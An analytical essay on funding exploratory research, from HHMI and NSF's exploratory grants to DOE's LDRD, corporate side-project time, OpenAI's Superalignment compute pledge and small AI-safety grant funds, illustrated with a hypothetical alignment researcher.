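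*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared NIH-funded scientists with investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder. A standard NIH grant pays for a specified project for three to five years and is hard to renew after a failure. HHMI typically appoints a person for five years, lets them change direction, and gives detailed feedback. Investigators who lose the appointment get two more years of funding while they close down their work or find other money.

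HHMI's first review was also lenient in practice. About 15% of the investigators lost their appointment at the first review, and 28% of those remaining lost it at the second. Their recent achievements predicted the decision only at the second review. This pattern is close to the contract in Manso's model, in which early results count for little and later ones for a lot.

HHMI did not choose people at random, so Azoulay and colleagues had to construct a comparison group. They started with 73 HHMI investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields but relied on grants such as the NIH's. They estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from factors such as career age, type of laboratory, NIH funding and earlier highly cited papers. Dropping people with no plausible counterpart in the other group left 69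 investigators and 348 prize winners. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI appointees, then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointment date.

On this estimate, HHMI appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%. The number that ranked in the top 5% of life sciences papers by citations rose by 55%, and the number in the top 1% rose by 97%. The investigators also moved further from their earlier topics, worked on newer ones and were cited in a wider range of journals.

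They also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier paper. For this measure, however, Azoulay and colleagues could compare the two groups only after appointment, not the change within each. Publishing 39% more papers with the same mix of successes and failures would also produce roughly this increase, so the change of topics is better evidence of exploration than the failures are.

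The comparison has other weaknesses. The committee may have spotted people who were about to branch out anyway, and weighting by past record can't rule this out. The investigators also had much more money, and per dollar they published no more than NIH-funded scientists. HHMI's terms come as a package, so the study can't separate the effects of the length of the appointment, the freedom to change direction, the feedback and the budget. Nintil, a blog on science and technology, called the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and questioned whether the approach would work beyond a narrow elite. Azoulay and colleagues also say it is unclear how easily, or at what cost, anyone could expand the programme.

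Even if the estimate is right, the benefit took four or five years to appear. For about the first three years after appointment, the two groups' output was much the same. A funder who compared them after one year would have concluded that the generous terms made no difference.

### What tolerance costs the funder

These studies start with people who already have a job or a grant. In *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) asked instead which projects a funder would start. In their model, a project has two stages, and the first reveals how promising the second is. Some investors stop if the first stage goes badly, while others have committed to continuing, perhaps to build a reputation for standing by the people they back.

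Petra's growth-ring project fits this model well. Suppose her £40,000 test has a 10% chance of finding the marks. If she finds them, the £600,000 project that follows is worth £2 million to the foundation. Otherwise it is worth nothing. A foundation that can stop after the test spends £40,000 for a 10% chance of gaining £1.4 million, an expected net gain of £100,000. A foundation that has promised to fund both stages spends £640,000 for an average return of £200,000. It should turn her down and fund something steadier, such as a project worth £700,000 whether or not its first stage goes well.

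Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf call a project more experimental if its first stage reveals more about its value, which is different from being risky. Their central result is that, for the same average payoff, a more experimental project is more likely to get funding only from an investor who is free to stop. Promising not to stop after early failure makes researchers more willing to explore, but it makes funders less willing to back them in the first place. They also show that if most applicants dislike early termination, every investor may make this promise to attract them, leaving nobody to fund the most experimental ideas.

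They illustrate the point with two doctoral programmes. Chicago had a reputation for dropping many students after the general exams, while MIT graduated most of those it admitted, so Chicago could risk admitting more unconventional students. They give no admissions data, so the comparison is not evidence.

The argument applies most strongly to funders who need each investment to be worth its cost. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf accept that universities and governments can tolerate failure and still pay for radical work, because these institutions don't seek a financial return. An alignment foundation doesn't seek one either, but its budget is limited, so it can't give anyone else the £600,000 it spends on continuing after a bad result. The problem is small if the second stage is cheap or if the first stage reveals little.

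A funder's freedom to stop funding a project also affects which ideas get money. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that venture capitalists were making more small investments that they were likely to abandon. This favoured ideas whose prospects become clear quickly and cheaply over complex technologies whose early tests cost more and reveal less. An alignment funder that copied them might back many projects like Petra's and few that need years of theory first.

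A funder can reconcile the two sides of the argument more easily by separating support for the person from support for the project. The foundation could promise Petra three months' living costs, about £20,000, if it stops her project after the test. At a 90% chance of stopping, this costs £18,000 on average and cuts the foundation's expected gain from £100,000 to £82,000, so the test is still worth funding. The golden parachute and HHMI's two-year wind-down work on the same principle.

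### Grants that need renewing every six or twelve months

A short alignment grant usually pays a fixed sum and ends with a decision about renewal. In Manso's model, a series of short contracts works as well as a long one for getting people to use a known method. A funder who wants more of an established line of work can therefore renew it every year without weakening incentives.

Manso proves, however, that contracts covering only one period at a time are always worse than the best long contract at inducing exploration, and sometimes cannot induce it at all. The first short contract can reward success, which favours the known method, or failure, which favours doing nothing. In the numerical example above, short contracts cannot induce exploration even if both methods take the same effort.

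Real grantees care about more than continued funding, but they do need an income. Suppose Petra could spend her six months on a safe project with an 80% chance of earning a six-month renewal, or on the growth rings test, which has a 10% chance of leading to three more years of work. If she counts only the further months of funding she can expect, the safe project gives her 4.8 months and the test 3.6. If anyone whose grant ends receives three months' support, the figures become 5.4 and 6.3, and she has a reason to run the test.

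Paying everyone who fails would also reward a grantee who did nothing. But alignment funders usually know more than the employer in the model, because they can read a grantee's code, notes and negative results. Manso adds that an employer who has some evidence of which method a worker used should base part of the pay on that evidence. A funder can therefore make the extra three months depend on whether Petra ran the test she described and ran it well, regardless of what she found.

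Extending a grant from six months to a year would help less than changing what the renewal depends on. A grantee who must show a positive result in month ten is still better off with the safe project, and writing the application leaves only eight or nine months to get that result. The biology study doesn't show how long a grant should be, since even its stricter funder paid for three to five years at a time. But it suggests that researchers who need to learn a new field may have little to show after one year or even three. To support them, a funder would have to commit to several years at the outset and, for the reason Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf give, be selective about whom it chose.

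## Exploration budgets at science funders

Incentives matter within the funder as well as among grantees, because someone at the funder has to choose an untested idea over a safer one and answer for it if it fails. Science funders have tried two main ways of encouraging such choices. Some let individual officers make small exploratory grants on their own judgement, and others hold a separate competition for unusual ideas, with its own judges.

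### Grants on an officer's own judgement

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds basic research in most fields outside medicine. It normally sends a proposal to several outside experts, and a programme officer weighs their reviews before recommending whether to fund it. Critics had long complained that these reviewers were hostile to unorthodox ideas. Seiken reports in *NSF Program Attempts To Address Concerns Of Peer Review Critics* that NSF responded in 1989 by introducing Small Grants for Exploratory Research (SGER).

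From 1990, any NSF programme officer could award up to $200,000 for up to two years without asking an outside reviewer. The researcher usually discussed the idea with the officer before sending a proposal of a few pages. The guidelines covered untested ideas, new approaches to established topics, and urgent work such as collecting data after a disaster. NSF later raised the ceiling to $400,000, but most grants stayed far below it. Wagner and Alexander (2013), in *Evaluating transformative research programmes*, counted 4,972 awards worth $284 million, an average of less than $60,000 each.

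An SGER grant had no second stage. A grantee who found something promising had to write an ordinary proposal for outside review, so SGER postponed that review until there was some evidence to assess.

One of the scheme's successes began in the early 1990s, when two researchers wondered whether a nanopore, a hole a few billionths of a metre wide, could detect genetic material. When they applied, no peer-reviewed paper had suggested using nanopores to sequence DNA. The team later showed that a membrane with such pores could detect DNA and RNA and measure the strands' length. Their work laid the foundation for a new method of rapid sequencing.

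### The money officers left unspent

NSF's director, Erich Bloch, had hoped for "widespread use" of the grants. Officers could commit up to 5% of funds to them, but an internal review in 2001 found that they made up only about 0.6% of the agency's operating budget, roughly an eighth of what was allowed. If the staff of Petra's foundation could spend £1 million on odd ideas and used the same share, they would spend £120,000, enough for three projects the size of hers instead of 25.

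Wagner and Alexander suggest that NSF may not have rewarded officers for taking risks. They infer this partly from the low spending and partly from a success rate they considered too high for a risky scheme. They interviewed 20 programme managers but did not measure officers' reasons for holding back.

Competition from ordinary proposals may be enough to explain the low spending, even if officers were not timid. The 5% was a limit, and no money was set aside for exploratory grants. SGER was not a separate programme, so an officer who made no exploratory grants could presumably spend the money on ordinary ones, and there were plenty of good candidates. *Merit Review Process Fiscal Year 2021 Digest* (Rissi, 2023) reports that in 2021 NSF turned down nearly 1,500 proposals, requesting $1.7 billion in total, whose ratings were at least as high as the average for funded proposals. An officer who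 funds an untested idea has to reject someone whose work several experts have just praised, and has no reviews to support the choice.

Demand may also have been low. Seiken described the grants as still not widely known, and researchers who had never heard of them would not have called an officer.

### EAGER, with the same discretion and a little more money

In January 2009 NSF split SGER into two schemes, RAPID for urgent work and EArly-concept Grants for Exploratory Research (EAGER) for exploratory work. Officers can still award EAGER grants without outside review. According to NSF (2017), EAGER spending rose from $49 million (0.7% of the agency's obligations) in 2011 to $103 million (1.4%) in 2015. Its share fell to 1.2% in 2016.

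The average conceals large differences between NSF's directorates, the divisions that cover groups of fields.

| Directorate, 2016 | EAGER awards | Average award | Share of the directorate's obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 176 | $192,000 | 3.6% |
| Engineering | 155 | $146,000 | 2.5% |
| Social sciences | 32 | $130,000 | 1.5% |
| Biology | 40 | $260,000 | 1.2% |
| Education | 43 | $188,000 | 0.8% |
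| Mathematics and physical sciences | 27 | $224,000 | 0.4% |
| Geosciences | 45 | $115,000 | 0.4% |

All seven worked under the same rules, yet computer science devoted nine times as large a share to EAGER as geosciences did. Some fields may have more ideas that a small grant can test, but local habit could also explain much of the gap, and the figures don't show how much each contributes. A funder that permits exploratory grants but leaves their use to staff shouldn't expect to know how much exploration it will get.

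The number of awards has since fallen, from 498 in 2018 to 283 in 2021, according to Rissi. In 2021 NSF funded 75% of EAGER proposals, against 26% of all proposals. SGER's success rate was just as high, which Wagner and Alexander attribute to earlier conversations in which officers steered away many people whose ideas they would have refused. The success rate is therefore a poor measure of how selective the scheme is.

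On 8 December 2025, NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) raised the limit on an EAGER grant from $300,000 to $400,000, still for up to two years. The higher limit does not itself add money, and NSF has said that it has no specific budget target for potentially transformative research, so EAGER competes with everything else the agency funds. The agency has also been making fewer awards. Partway through the 2026 fiscal year, the university association AAU reported that none of NSF's eight directorates was on track to match its average number of awards for 2021 to 2024. The mathematics and physical sciences directorate had made 550, compared with an average of 1,350 by the same point in those years. These counts don't separate out EAGER, but if its grants get larger while NSF makes fewer awards, the agency could easily end up funding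 fewer unusual ideas.

NSF has also tried replacing outside review with a second sponsor. Applicants to its INSPIRE initiative for interdisciplinary and potentially transformative work had to win support from more than one directorate, and NSF staff then reviewed the proposals internally (Bobronnikov 2017, *Evaluating a Grant Selection Process for NSF Inspire*). Requiring a second sponsor would spread the blame for a failure, but it also gives another office the chance to reject the proposal.

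### A competition with a lottery

A scheme that begins with a conversation favours people who know whom to contact. The Volkswagen Foundation, a private research funder in Germany, took the opposite approach with "Experiment!", which ran from 2013 to 2021. It offered researchers in the natural sciences, life sciences and engineering up to €120,000 for up to 18 months. Röbbecke and Simon (2023), in *Riskante Forschung und teilrandomisierte Begutachtungsverfahren*, describe an anonymous application of at most three pages. The foundation accepted failure as a legitimate outcome and did not want preliminary results, because the idea was supposed to be entirely new.

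Short applications are common in these schemes. The Gates Foundation's Grand Challenges Explorations asked for two pages and did not require preliminary data. ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, offers small grants called opportunity seeds alongside larger programmes such as Safeguarded AI.

A short form attracts a crowd, however. "Experiment!" drew more than 5,000 applications and funded 183 of them, or fewer than 4%. Knoke, in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, explains how the foundation chose:

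1. Foundation staff cut each round's applications to a shortlist of 80 to 120.
2. Two members of an outside jury with relevant expertise judged whether each shortlisted proposal deserved funding.
3. The whole jury met and picked the best 15 to 20.
4. From 2017, all the proposals that the jury thought fundable, including its favourites, went into a lottery drum, and the foundation drew about as many again.

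Unlike NSF's officers, the jury had no ordinary proposals to choose from, so caution could not lead it to fund those instead of bold ones. It could still favour the least bold ideas, and the lottery was partly meant to guard against that. But chance played a smaller role than in a pure lottery, because staff screened the applications first and an idea they found absurd never entered the draw. In 2018, for example, the foundation received 645 applications, so staff must have turned down more than four-fifths of them before the jury saw any.

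The lottery allowed the jury's choices to be compared with a random draw from the same pool. According to Knoke, 60% of projects in each group produced publications, and the groups did not differ in patent applications. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) reports that later funding and careers were also similar. In Röbbecke and Simon's survey, 70% of grantees had seen a danger that lotteries would select weaker projects, but the randomly drawn projects did about as well on these measures.

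Each group contained only about 60 projects, however, so a real gap of ten percentage points in publication rates could easily have gone unnoticed. The jury's favourites were also in the lottery draw, which would have made the groups more alike. If about 3% of bold projects lead to something transformative, each group would contain fewer than two of them on average, too few to compare the groups on the kind of work the scheme was meant to fund. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that, once staff and jury had removed the proposals they thought unfundable, further ranking by the jury made no visible difference to ordinary output.

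That still matters to a funder, because ranking takes time. A funder can save more by drawing lots first and reviewing only the winners. *Lottery before peer review* (2025) estimates that this order costs 68% less than conventional single-stage review. Drawing lots first also discards good ideas unread, which is a serious drawback if there are only a few.

The lottery also changed who received money. Women submitted one in six of the funded proposals before 2017 and one in four afterwards, in line with their share of applicants. Knoke attributes the increase to the larger number of early-career researchers among the winners. A funder trying to look beyond its own established views may benefit from funding new people even if their publication rate is no higher.

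### Too weak, or fundable anyway

Critics of undirected money complain that it goes to work too weak to pass normal review or to work that someone would have funded anyway, and a single portfolio can have both problems.

The first complaint has some support from a pilot that NSF's engineering directorate began in 1987, before SGER. A brief assessment concluded that the funded projects would have fared badly in peer review, often because their ideas were undeveloped or untested. But exploratory grants exist to develop and test ideas, so what happened to the ideas later matters more. In Wagner and Alexander's survey, two-thirds of the SGER grantees who responded had used their results as the basis for an ordinary proposal or planned to. Among those known to have submitted one, 73% had won funding, compared with NSF's usual success rate of about a quarter, and another 9% were waiting for a decision.

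Grantees whose ideas failed had little reason to apply again, so 73% overstates how often the small grants succeeded. About two in five of all survey respondents had turned an exploratory grant into an ordinary one. That rate is hard to reconcile with the claim that officers were mostly funding weak work, but it fits the second complaint fairly well, since some of these projects might have passed outside review at the start.

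Grantees' reasons for choosing SGER support the same conclusion. Only about a quarter said that an extremely important reason was that reviewers might find their idea too risky, unconventional, new or controversial. Many of the rest may have wanted a quick decision on a short application, though some could have worried about reviewers without rating that worry extremely important.

The "Experiment!" grantees gave a more favourable account. They told Röbbecke and Simon that the scheme let them try ideas that would have had no chance with other funders, and one described building a safe component into every ordinary proposal. But these grantees had just won, and a participant at a workshop reported by the Volkswagen Foundation (2021) remarked that with a 3% success rate, it was no surprise that grantees liked the lottery. Röbbecke and Simon did not survey the applicants who lost. If many of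 those applicants found money elsewhere for the same idea, the scheme was largely paying for work that would have happened anyway.

Wagner and Alexander's best-known finding is that more than 10% of SGER projects led to transformative results, whereas a 2007 National Academies report had suggested expecting about 3%. They conclude that officers were still too cautious and should have funded more projects that failed. But they identified candidates largely from grantees' survey answers and officers' comments, then checked them against citations and other documents. They also credited some grants that only opened up an area in which other people later made the advance. This approach produces a higher count than a strict definition would, and they had no ordinary grants to assess the same way. The 10% figure therefore can't show that SGER outperformed normal review or that its officers were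 too cautious.

A deeper problem with judging such a scheme by its success rate is that, as Wagner and Alexander acknowledge, too many successes make it look timid and too many failures make its managers look foolish. Critics can fault almost any result unless the funder says in advance what rate it expects and how it will count successes.

Wagner and Alexander thought a lack of control groups ruled out a proper comparison. The Volkswagen lottery is one way round this, and Technopolis' *Evaluation of the ESRC Transformative Research Scheme* describes another that doesn't need a lottery. The scheme, run by the UK's Economic and Social Research Council, chose projects from anonymous two-page applications and a presentation. For the evaluation, senior academics compared the scheme's outputs with those of the council's standard grants without knowing which were which. An alignment foundation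 could compare its exploratory and ordinary grants in the same way. Two years after refusing applicants, it could also write to ask them whether anyone else had funded the work.

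## Protected exploratory time inside mission-driven laboratories

NSF's officers left most of their exploratory allowance unspent, probably in part because the same money could also pay for ordinary grants. A mission-driven laboratory faces a similar choice every week. If each of its 100 researchers can spend a tenth of their time on their own ideas, a manager whose main project falls behind can gain the equivalent of ten extra researchers by suspending the rule. Somebody might have made a discovery in that time, but nobody will notice the loss. The manager will probably have an equally good reason to suspend the rule at the next deadline, so the protected time is unlikely to last if managers under pressure can take it back.

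### A charge on every programme

The US Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, whose work ranges from maintaining nuclear weapons to running particle accelerators. Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD) allows each director to spend part of the laboratory's income on research the laboratory chooses itself. The department's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had allowed some research of this kind, partly to keep good scientists. The department formalised the practice in 1985 and named it LDRD in 1991.

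The money comes from a charge on nearly all of a laboratory's work, including work for other government agencies. The laboratory adds the same percentage to the cost of each programme and accounts for the proceeds separately. At Sandia, one of the three nuclear weapons laboratories, the rate was 5.48% in the 2025 fiscal year, so an agency that bought $1 million of research there contributed about $55,000 to projects it had not chosen.

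The laboratories spent $1.01 billion, or 4.25% of their cost base, on 2,648 LDRD projects in fiscal year 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026). The department's *Report on Laboratory Directed Research and Development* (2024) puts spending two years earlier at $872 million. At the 2025 rate, Petra's foundation would set aside £425,000 of its £10 million.

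Congress limits how much the laboratories may take and has changed the limit several times. It was 6% for most of the 1990s, 4% in 2000, 8% from 2006 and 6% again from 2014. In 2015 Congress also set a minimum for the three weapons laboratories. The U.S. Code's *Laboratory-directed research and development programs* required that they receive between 5% and 7% of the department's national security funding for this purpose.

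LDRD spending depends heavily on Congress, which in 2000 lowered the ceiling for one year and barred the laboratories from using environmental clean-up money for LDRD. Spending at the nine largest laboratories with several missions fell by 30%, from $281 million to $197 million, according to *National Laboratories* (2001), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

| Laboratory | LDRD rate, 1999 | 2000 | 2025 |
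|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia (weapons) | 5.80% | 3.75% | 5.48% |
| Los Alamos (weapons) | 5.65% | 3.81% | 5.54% |
| Livermore (weapons) | 5.42% | 3.31% | 5.92% |
| Argonne | 3.90% | 3.58% | 2.84% |
| Berkeley | 3.10% | 2.70% | 2.43% |
| Pacific Northwest | 2.78% | 2.67% | 2.99% |
| Oak Ridge | 2.20% | 2.52% | 3.07% |
| Idaho | 1.95% | 0.70% | 2.93% |
| Brookhaven | 1.32% | 1.39% | 3.57% |

In 2025 the weapons laboratories spent 5.6% of their cost base on LDRD, while the other 14 laboratories spent 2.9%. The legal minimum didn't create this gap, since the table shows a similar one in 1999, long before there was a minimum. GAO reported that the other laboratories spent less partly because their regular programmes already included more basic science. The minimum may help prevent another cut like the one in 2000.

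Unlike NSF's exploratory allowance, money a laboratory has collected for LDRD can't go to an ordinary project that looks safer. The Department of Energy's current rules, *Laboratory Directed Research and Development* (2026), forbid laboratories to add it to a task that the department or another customer already funds. They also generally rule out projects that would need other money to reach their technical goals, so a programme manager can't easily use LDRD to start something the main budget will have to finish.

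A less obvious way to take money back is to leave it in the account but charge the laboratory's general running costs to it. Congress ordered a trial ban on this at the weapons laboratories in 2016 and made the ban permanent in 2022. The department's current order applies it to all LDRD programmes. A foundation would be doing the same thing if it reserved £1 million for odd ideas and then charged £200,000 of office rent to the reserve.

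### Relevance in place of an impact story

An LDRD project must be at the forefront of science and relevant to the department's missions. The order doesn't require researchers to lay out the steps from their work to a result. One Los Alamos project on how lightning starts qualifies because systems that watch for nuclear explosions have to tell them apart from lightning. Petra could probably meet a similar standard, because growth rings in a neural network would clearly bear on what the network has learned, even though she can't say how that would make it safer.

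Most laboratories choose projects once a year. Staff submit proposals, panels of scientists and managers rank them, and the director decides. The order says that a significant number should come from individual researchers or small teams. Projects normally last no more than three years, and in 2025 they cost an average of $380,000 for the year. Los Alamos also offers one-year "seedlings" of about $150,000 to test the riskiest part of a new idea.

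The Department of Energy has recently given the laboratories more freedom. *Laboratory Directed Research and Development* (2006) required the department's local office to approve each project every year. The order of August 2026 drops project-by-project approval and requires a new programme plan only every five years, or sooner if the selection process changes significantly. This may not reduce oversight much, since GAO found in 2001 that the department's reviews rarely stopped a project. But the new order no longer lists support for high-risk, potentially high-value research among the programme's objectives, as the 2006 order did.

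It is unclear how much of the money pays for exploration. In 2025, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory put 51% of its LDRD money into what it calls exploratory research and 38% into strategic initiatives on known mission problems. The rest went to three smaller categories. Two of these, meant for "out-of-the-box thinking" and for ideas that might overturn a paradigm, received 10% between them, according to the laboratory's *LDRD FY25 Program Overview* (2026). That is about 0.6% of the laboratory's cost base, roughly the share that NSF's officers devoted to exploratory grants. Counting only those two categories is too strict, since much of the 51% probably qualifies as exploration too. But a funder that copies the 6% headline rate should not assume that all of it would pay for exploration.

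The balance also shifts within the rules. Livermore's strategic initiatives rose from 27% of its LDRD money around 2000 to 38% in 2025. Los Alamos's leaders made a more deliberate change, expanding the Director's Initiatives in 2024 to support near-term priorities, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *FY24 Annual Progress Report*. Senior leaders champion these projects, and reviewers check each one without comparing it with rivals. Their share of the money rose from 14% in 2024 to 22% in 2025, according to the laboratory's *FY25 Annual Progress Report*.

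The extra money for these initiatives came from Directed Research, the large projects tied to the laboratory's long-term strategy, whose share fell from 44% to 36%. Exploratory Research, which Los Alamos describes as its most important channel for bottom-up work, received 25% in both years. The two categories that leaders steer most closely together took about 58% in both years, but more of that money went to work with an early payoff. This is a mild version of the drift towards exploitation that March described, within a legally protected fund.

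Near-term priorities can be good choices. One of the 2025 initiatives tests AI systems across Los Alamos's work and assesses their risks in areas such as biosecurity, which many alignment funders would gladly pay for. But it received funding because senior leaders wanted it, while an unknown researcher with a strange proposal would have had to win a competition.

### Patents, recruits and the auditors

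The laboratories defend LDRD mainly by comparing its share of their output with its share of their costs. At Livermore, which spent about 6% of its cost base on LDRD in 2025, the programme played a key role in 88 of the laboratory's 147 patents and 76 of its 238 copyrights, most of them for computer code. Livermore claimed in its 2018 account that LDRD also produced far more publications per dollar than any of its other programmes. Los Alamos traced more than half of its 2024 patents to LDRD.

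These comparisons almost certainly make the programme look more productive than it is. Much of the other 94% of Livermore's costs comes from work that nobody would expect to produce patents, such as looking after weapons and running large facilities. It would be fairer to compare LDRD with the laboratory's other research. A patent also counts if LDRD played a key role at some point, even if another programme paid for most of the development. In its summary, Livermore attributes more than half of its records of invention, the internal reports that may lead to patents, to LDRD, but its own figures show the share falling from 60% in 2021 to 48% in 2025.

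Recruitment may be the better argument for protected time. Universities don't teach nuclear weapons science, so the weapons laboratories have to attract good physicists with other work and train them afterwards. At Los Alamos, LDRD supported 63% of postdoctoral researchers in 2025. Livermore hired 41% of the postdoctoral researchers whom LDRD funded between 1993 and 1998, according to a departmental board cited by GAO. Without the hiring rate for postdoctoral researchers on other programmes, it isn't clear whether LDRD made people more likely to stay. The argument could also apply to an AI company that wants to hire researchers who value their freedom, but it justifies protected time as a staff benefit, regardless of what the researchers discover.

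GAO's 2001 audit tested compliance more than value. Two members of Congress had asked for it because they worried that some projects broke the rules. The auditors picked 25 projects at random, five at each of five laboratories, and all 25 met the department's guidelines. The test was not demanding, because besides being at the forefront of science, a project needed only one of three broad features, such as "advanced study of hypotheses, concepts, or innovative approaches".

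The auditors were more critical of how the laboratories reported results. Some laboratories used five measures and others more than a dozen, and managers disagreed about which ones mattered. Some said peer-reviewed papers should count for more than others. Many preferred success stories, especially for basic research that might take decades to prove useful, and pointed out that a project could miss its goals and still answer an important question. GAO recommended a common set of measures and later closed the recommendation after the department adopted one.

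Common measures let Congress compare laboratories, but they don't show what the same money would have achieved in the regular programmes. LDRD's long history shows that Congress and the laboratories have found it worth keeping, but that is weaker evidence of its value than a measured effect on discovery would be.

### Fifteen and twenty per cent time

The American manufacturer 3M has for decades encouraged technical staff to spend about 15% of their time on projects of their own. William Coyne, who headed the company's research and development in the 1990s, called the percentage essentially meaningless, because some people used much more and others none. He said it was meant to tell staff that the system had some slack. Someone with a good idea might still need the nerve to go against a laboratory manager's wishes.

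Google's founders described a similar rule in their 2004 letter to prospective shareholders. They encouraged employees to spend 20% of their time on whatever they thought would most benefit the company, and named Google News and an advertising product among the results. Laszlo Bock, then Google's head of personnel, wrote in *Work Rules!* (2015) that use of the time had risen and fallen over the years and stood at about 10% when last measured. He thought the idea mattered more than the exact amount.

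Both men may be right about the value of permission. Staff who know that their employer approves of side projects will probably share their ideas earlier and more openly. But an engineer whose manager sets her deadlines and writes her appraisal still has to justify the time herself. LDRD gives a researcher a project number for charging her hours, so she doesn't depend on her manager to overlook them. When hours aren't recorded, an allowance can last for decades because nobody can tell how little of it people use.

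In *Slack Time and Innovation* (2018), Ajay Agrawal, Christian Catalini, Avi Goldfarb and Hong Luo tested whether free time produces new projects. They studied American college breaks because companies rarely give out free time at random, whereas breaks free many people at once on dates unrelated to any particular idea. They counted projects launched on Kickstarter, a website where people raise money from the public, and found that more appeared in college areas during the breaks.

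This supports the claim that people start more projects when they give up less by spending time on them. A company might not get the same result from a free afternoon each week, because students on a break have no manager asking for the time back and their collaborators are free on the same days. Some students may also have had the idea during term and waited for the break to launch it. For an alignment laboratory, this suggests trying a block of several weeks for a whole team, which other work would also encroach on less easily than part of everyone's Friday.

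### The computing power promised to Superalignment

In AI research, time is of limited use without computing power, and researchers compete with their company's products for it. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The company said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years. This reserve was for alignment, which OpenAI already believed was important, so it was not an exploration budget. But the people in charge of it had the same reasons to take it back as they would have had with an exploration budget.

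Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and that it never received close to the promised 20%. Outsiders can't check this account against usage records, but it is consistent with Leike's public statement.

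OpenAI moved the remaining work into its other research teams. In July 2024 it told US senators that the 20% commitment had always covered safety work across the whole company, not one team. The original announcement partly supports that reading, since OpenAI called the new team its main research bet and said it expected other teams to contribute. But a broader commitment is easier to meet with work the company would have done anyway, such as testing products before release.

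The pledge also didn't say whether OpenAI would supply a quarter of the promised computing power each year or most of it at the end, so the team could receive far less than a quarter in its first year without the company clearly breaking its word. And because the amount was based on the computing power secured by July 2023, it would become a smaller share of OpenAI's total computing power as the company bought more chips. An LDRD rate, by contrast, applies to the current year's costs, so the fund grows with the laboratory.

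### Who can take the money back

At a national laboratory, a programme manager who is behind schedule can't lower the LDRD rate or spend the fund on an existing task. Only Congress can change the limits, and it has done so several times, but never because one project was late. At OpenAI, the leaders who had made the promise also decided who got the chips. 3M and Google left the decision largely to each employee and manager. LDRD also differs from all three in other ways, such as having steady public funding and no competitors racing to release a product, so its rules may not fully explain its survival.

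Separate accounting seems to matter even where there is no law. It doesn't stop a determined chief executive from cancelling a reserve, but it makes the cancellation visible. Los Alamos's shift towards near-term work is easy to describe because the laboratory publishes what each category received, whereas with 15% time there may be no such figures to publish. Google DeepMind's interpretability team instead sets time limits on its exploratory projects, but these don't guarantee how much exploration the team will do.

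An AI company could copy the useful parts of LDRD without legislation. It could reserve a set percentage of the computing power in use each month for exploratory teams, enforce the reserve through its scheduling software, and publish the hours they used. The contract that creates the reserve could require an outside trustee to approve any reduction. The company would also have to define exploration, since a reserve open to all "safety research" could go entirely to product testing. Reserved chips would sometimes sit idle if nobody else could borrow them, so the exploratory teams could lend theirs for a few days at a time, and the scheduler would return the same number of hours before the end of the quarter.

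## Small grants and regranting in AI safety

The rules that protect exploration inside a laboratory don't help a researcher without an employer. Someone in Petra's position would probably apply to one of a few small funds that cover living costs for some months. Two of these, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and Manifund, have published a good deal about their grants. At the LTFF, a small committee spends pooled donations, while Manifund is a website through which donors give individual experts budgets for making grants. Both practise hits-based giving, and their records show how it has worked in AI safety so far.

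### From application to payment

The LTFF paid 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, as Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *April 2023*. The average was about $37,000. An application usually goes through four steps:

1. The managers turn down plainly unsuitable applications without evaluating them in full. They funded 37.4% of all applications but 50.0% of those they evaluated, so about a quarter must have failed at this step.
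2. One manager investigates the application and may consult outside specialists.
3. Other managers give their views and vote. The grant has to clear a funding bar, which rises when the fund is short of money.
4. The fund pays the grantee, sometimes through a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and administers money for people who don't have one.

The median response time in that period was 29 days, but applicants can wait much longer when the fund is short of money. In mid-2023 it put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants above its funding bar.

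Manifund puts donors' money into budgets for regrantors, most of whom work in AI safety. Manifund (2025) offered each regrantor at least $100,000 and suggested grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Each regrantor decides alone which grants to recommend, often after talking with the recipient, and may approach people who haven't applied. Manifund's staff then screen the grant, get an agreement signed and send the money. When necessary, they can do this within a week of the regrantor's recommendation.

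Applicants can get money from the LTFF or Manifund without a full theory of change. The LTFF gave Gabriel Mukobi $40,680 towards a master's degree, although some managers doubted his research directions. According to Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, the managers didn't consider these doubts critical for a grant that would build his skills. Manifund's 2023 application form had headings for the project's goals, the use of the money, the team's record, other funding and possible harm, but none for how the work would reduce the risk from AI.

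Regrantors write that part themselves, in as much detail as they like. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave $200,000 to Forethought, which studies how society could handle superintelligent AI, and wrote out his understanding of its theory of change. Ngo, also a regrantor, justified $100,000 for the training organisation Apart Research in one sentence about hands-on experimentation. This arrangement suits researchers like Petra, who can't honestly say how their work will have an impact. The question about harm also partly addresses Dai's worry, since it applies to even the smallest grant.

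| | Long-Term Future Fund | Manifund regrants |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One manager investigates, several vote | One regrantor, after which staff screen the grant |
| Average grant | About $37,000 (2022–23) | About $14,000 (2025 cycle) |
| Speed | Median reply in 29 days (2022–23) | Under a week from recommendation to payment when needed |
| Who makes the case for impact | Mainly the managers, by comparison with other grants | The regrantor, in public |
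| What the public sees | Periodic reports, with privacy for grantees who ask | The application, the regrantor's reasons and the grantee's updates |

Neither funder gives outsiders a reliable record of results. According to the LTFF's 2022–23 report, 52 grantees who had received a total of $1.41 million asked the fund not to publish anything about their grants. Manifund publishes grantees' updates, but these can arrive long after the work ends.

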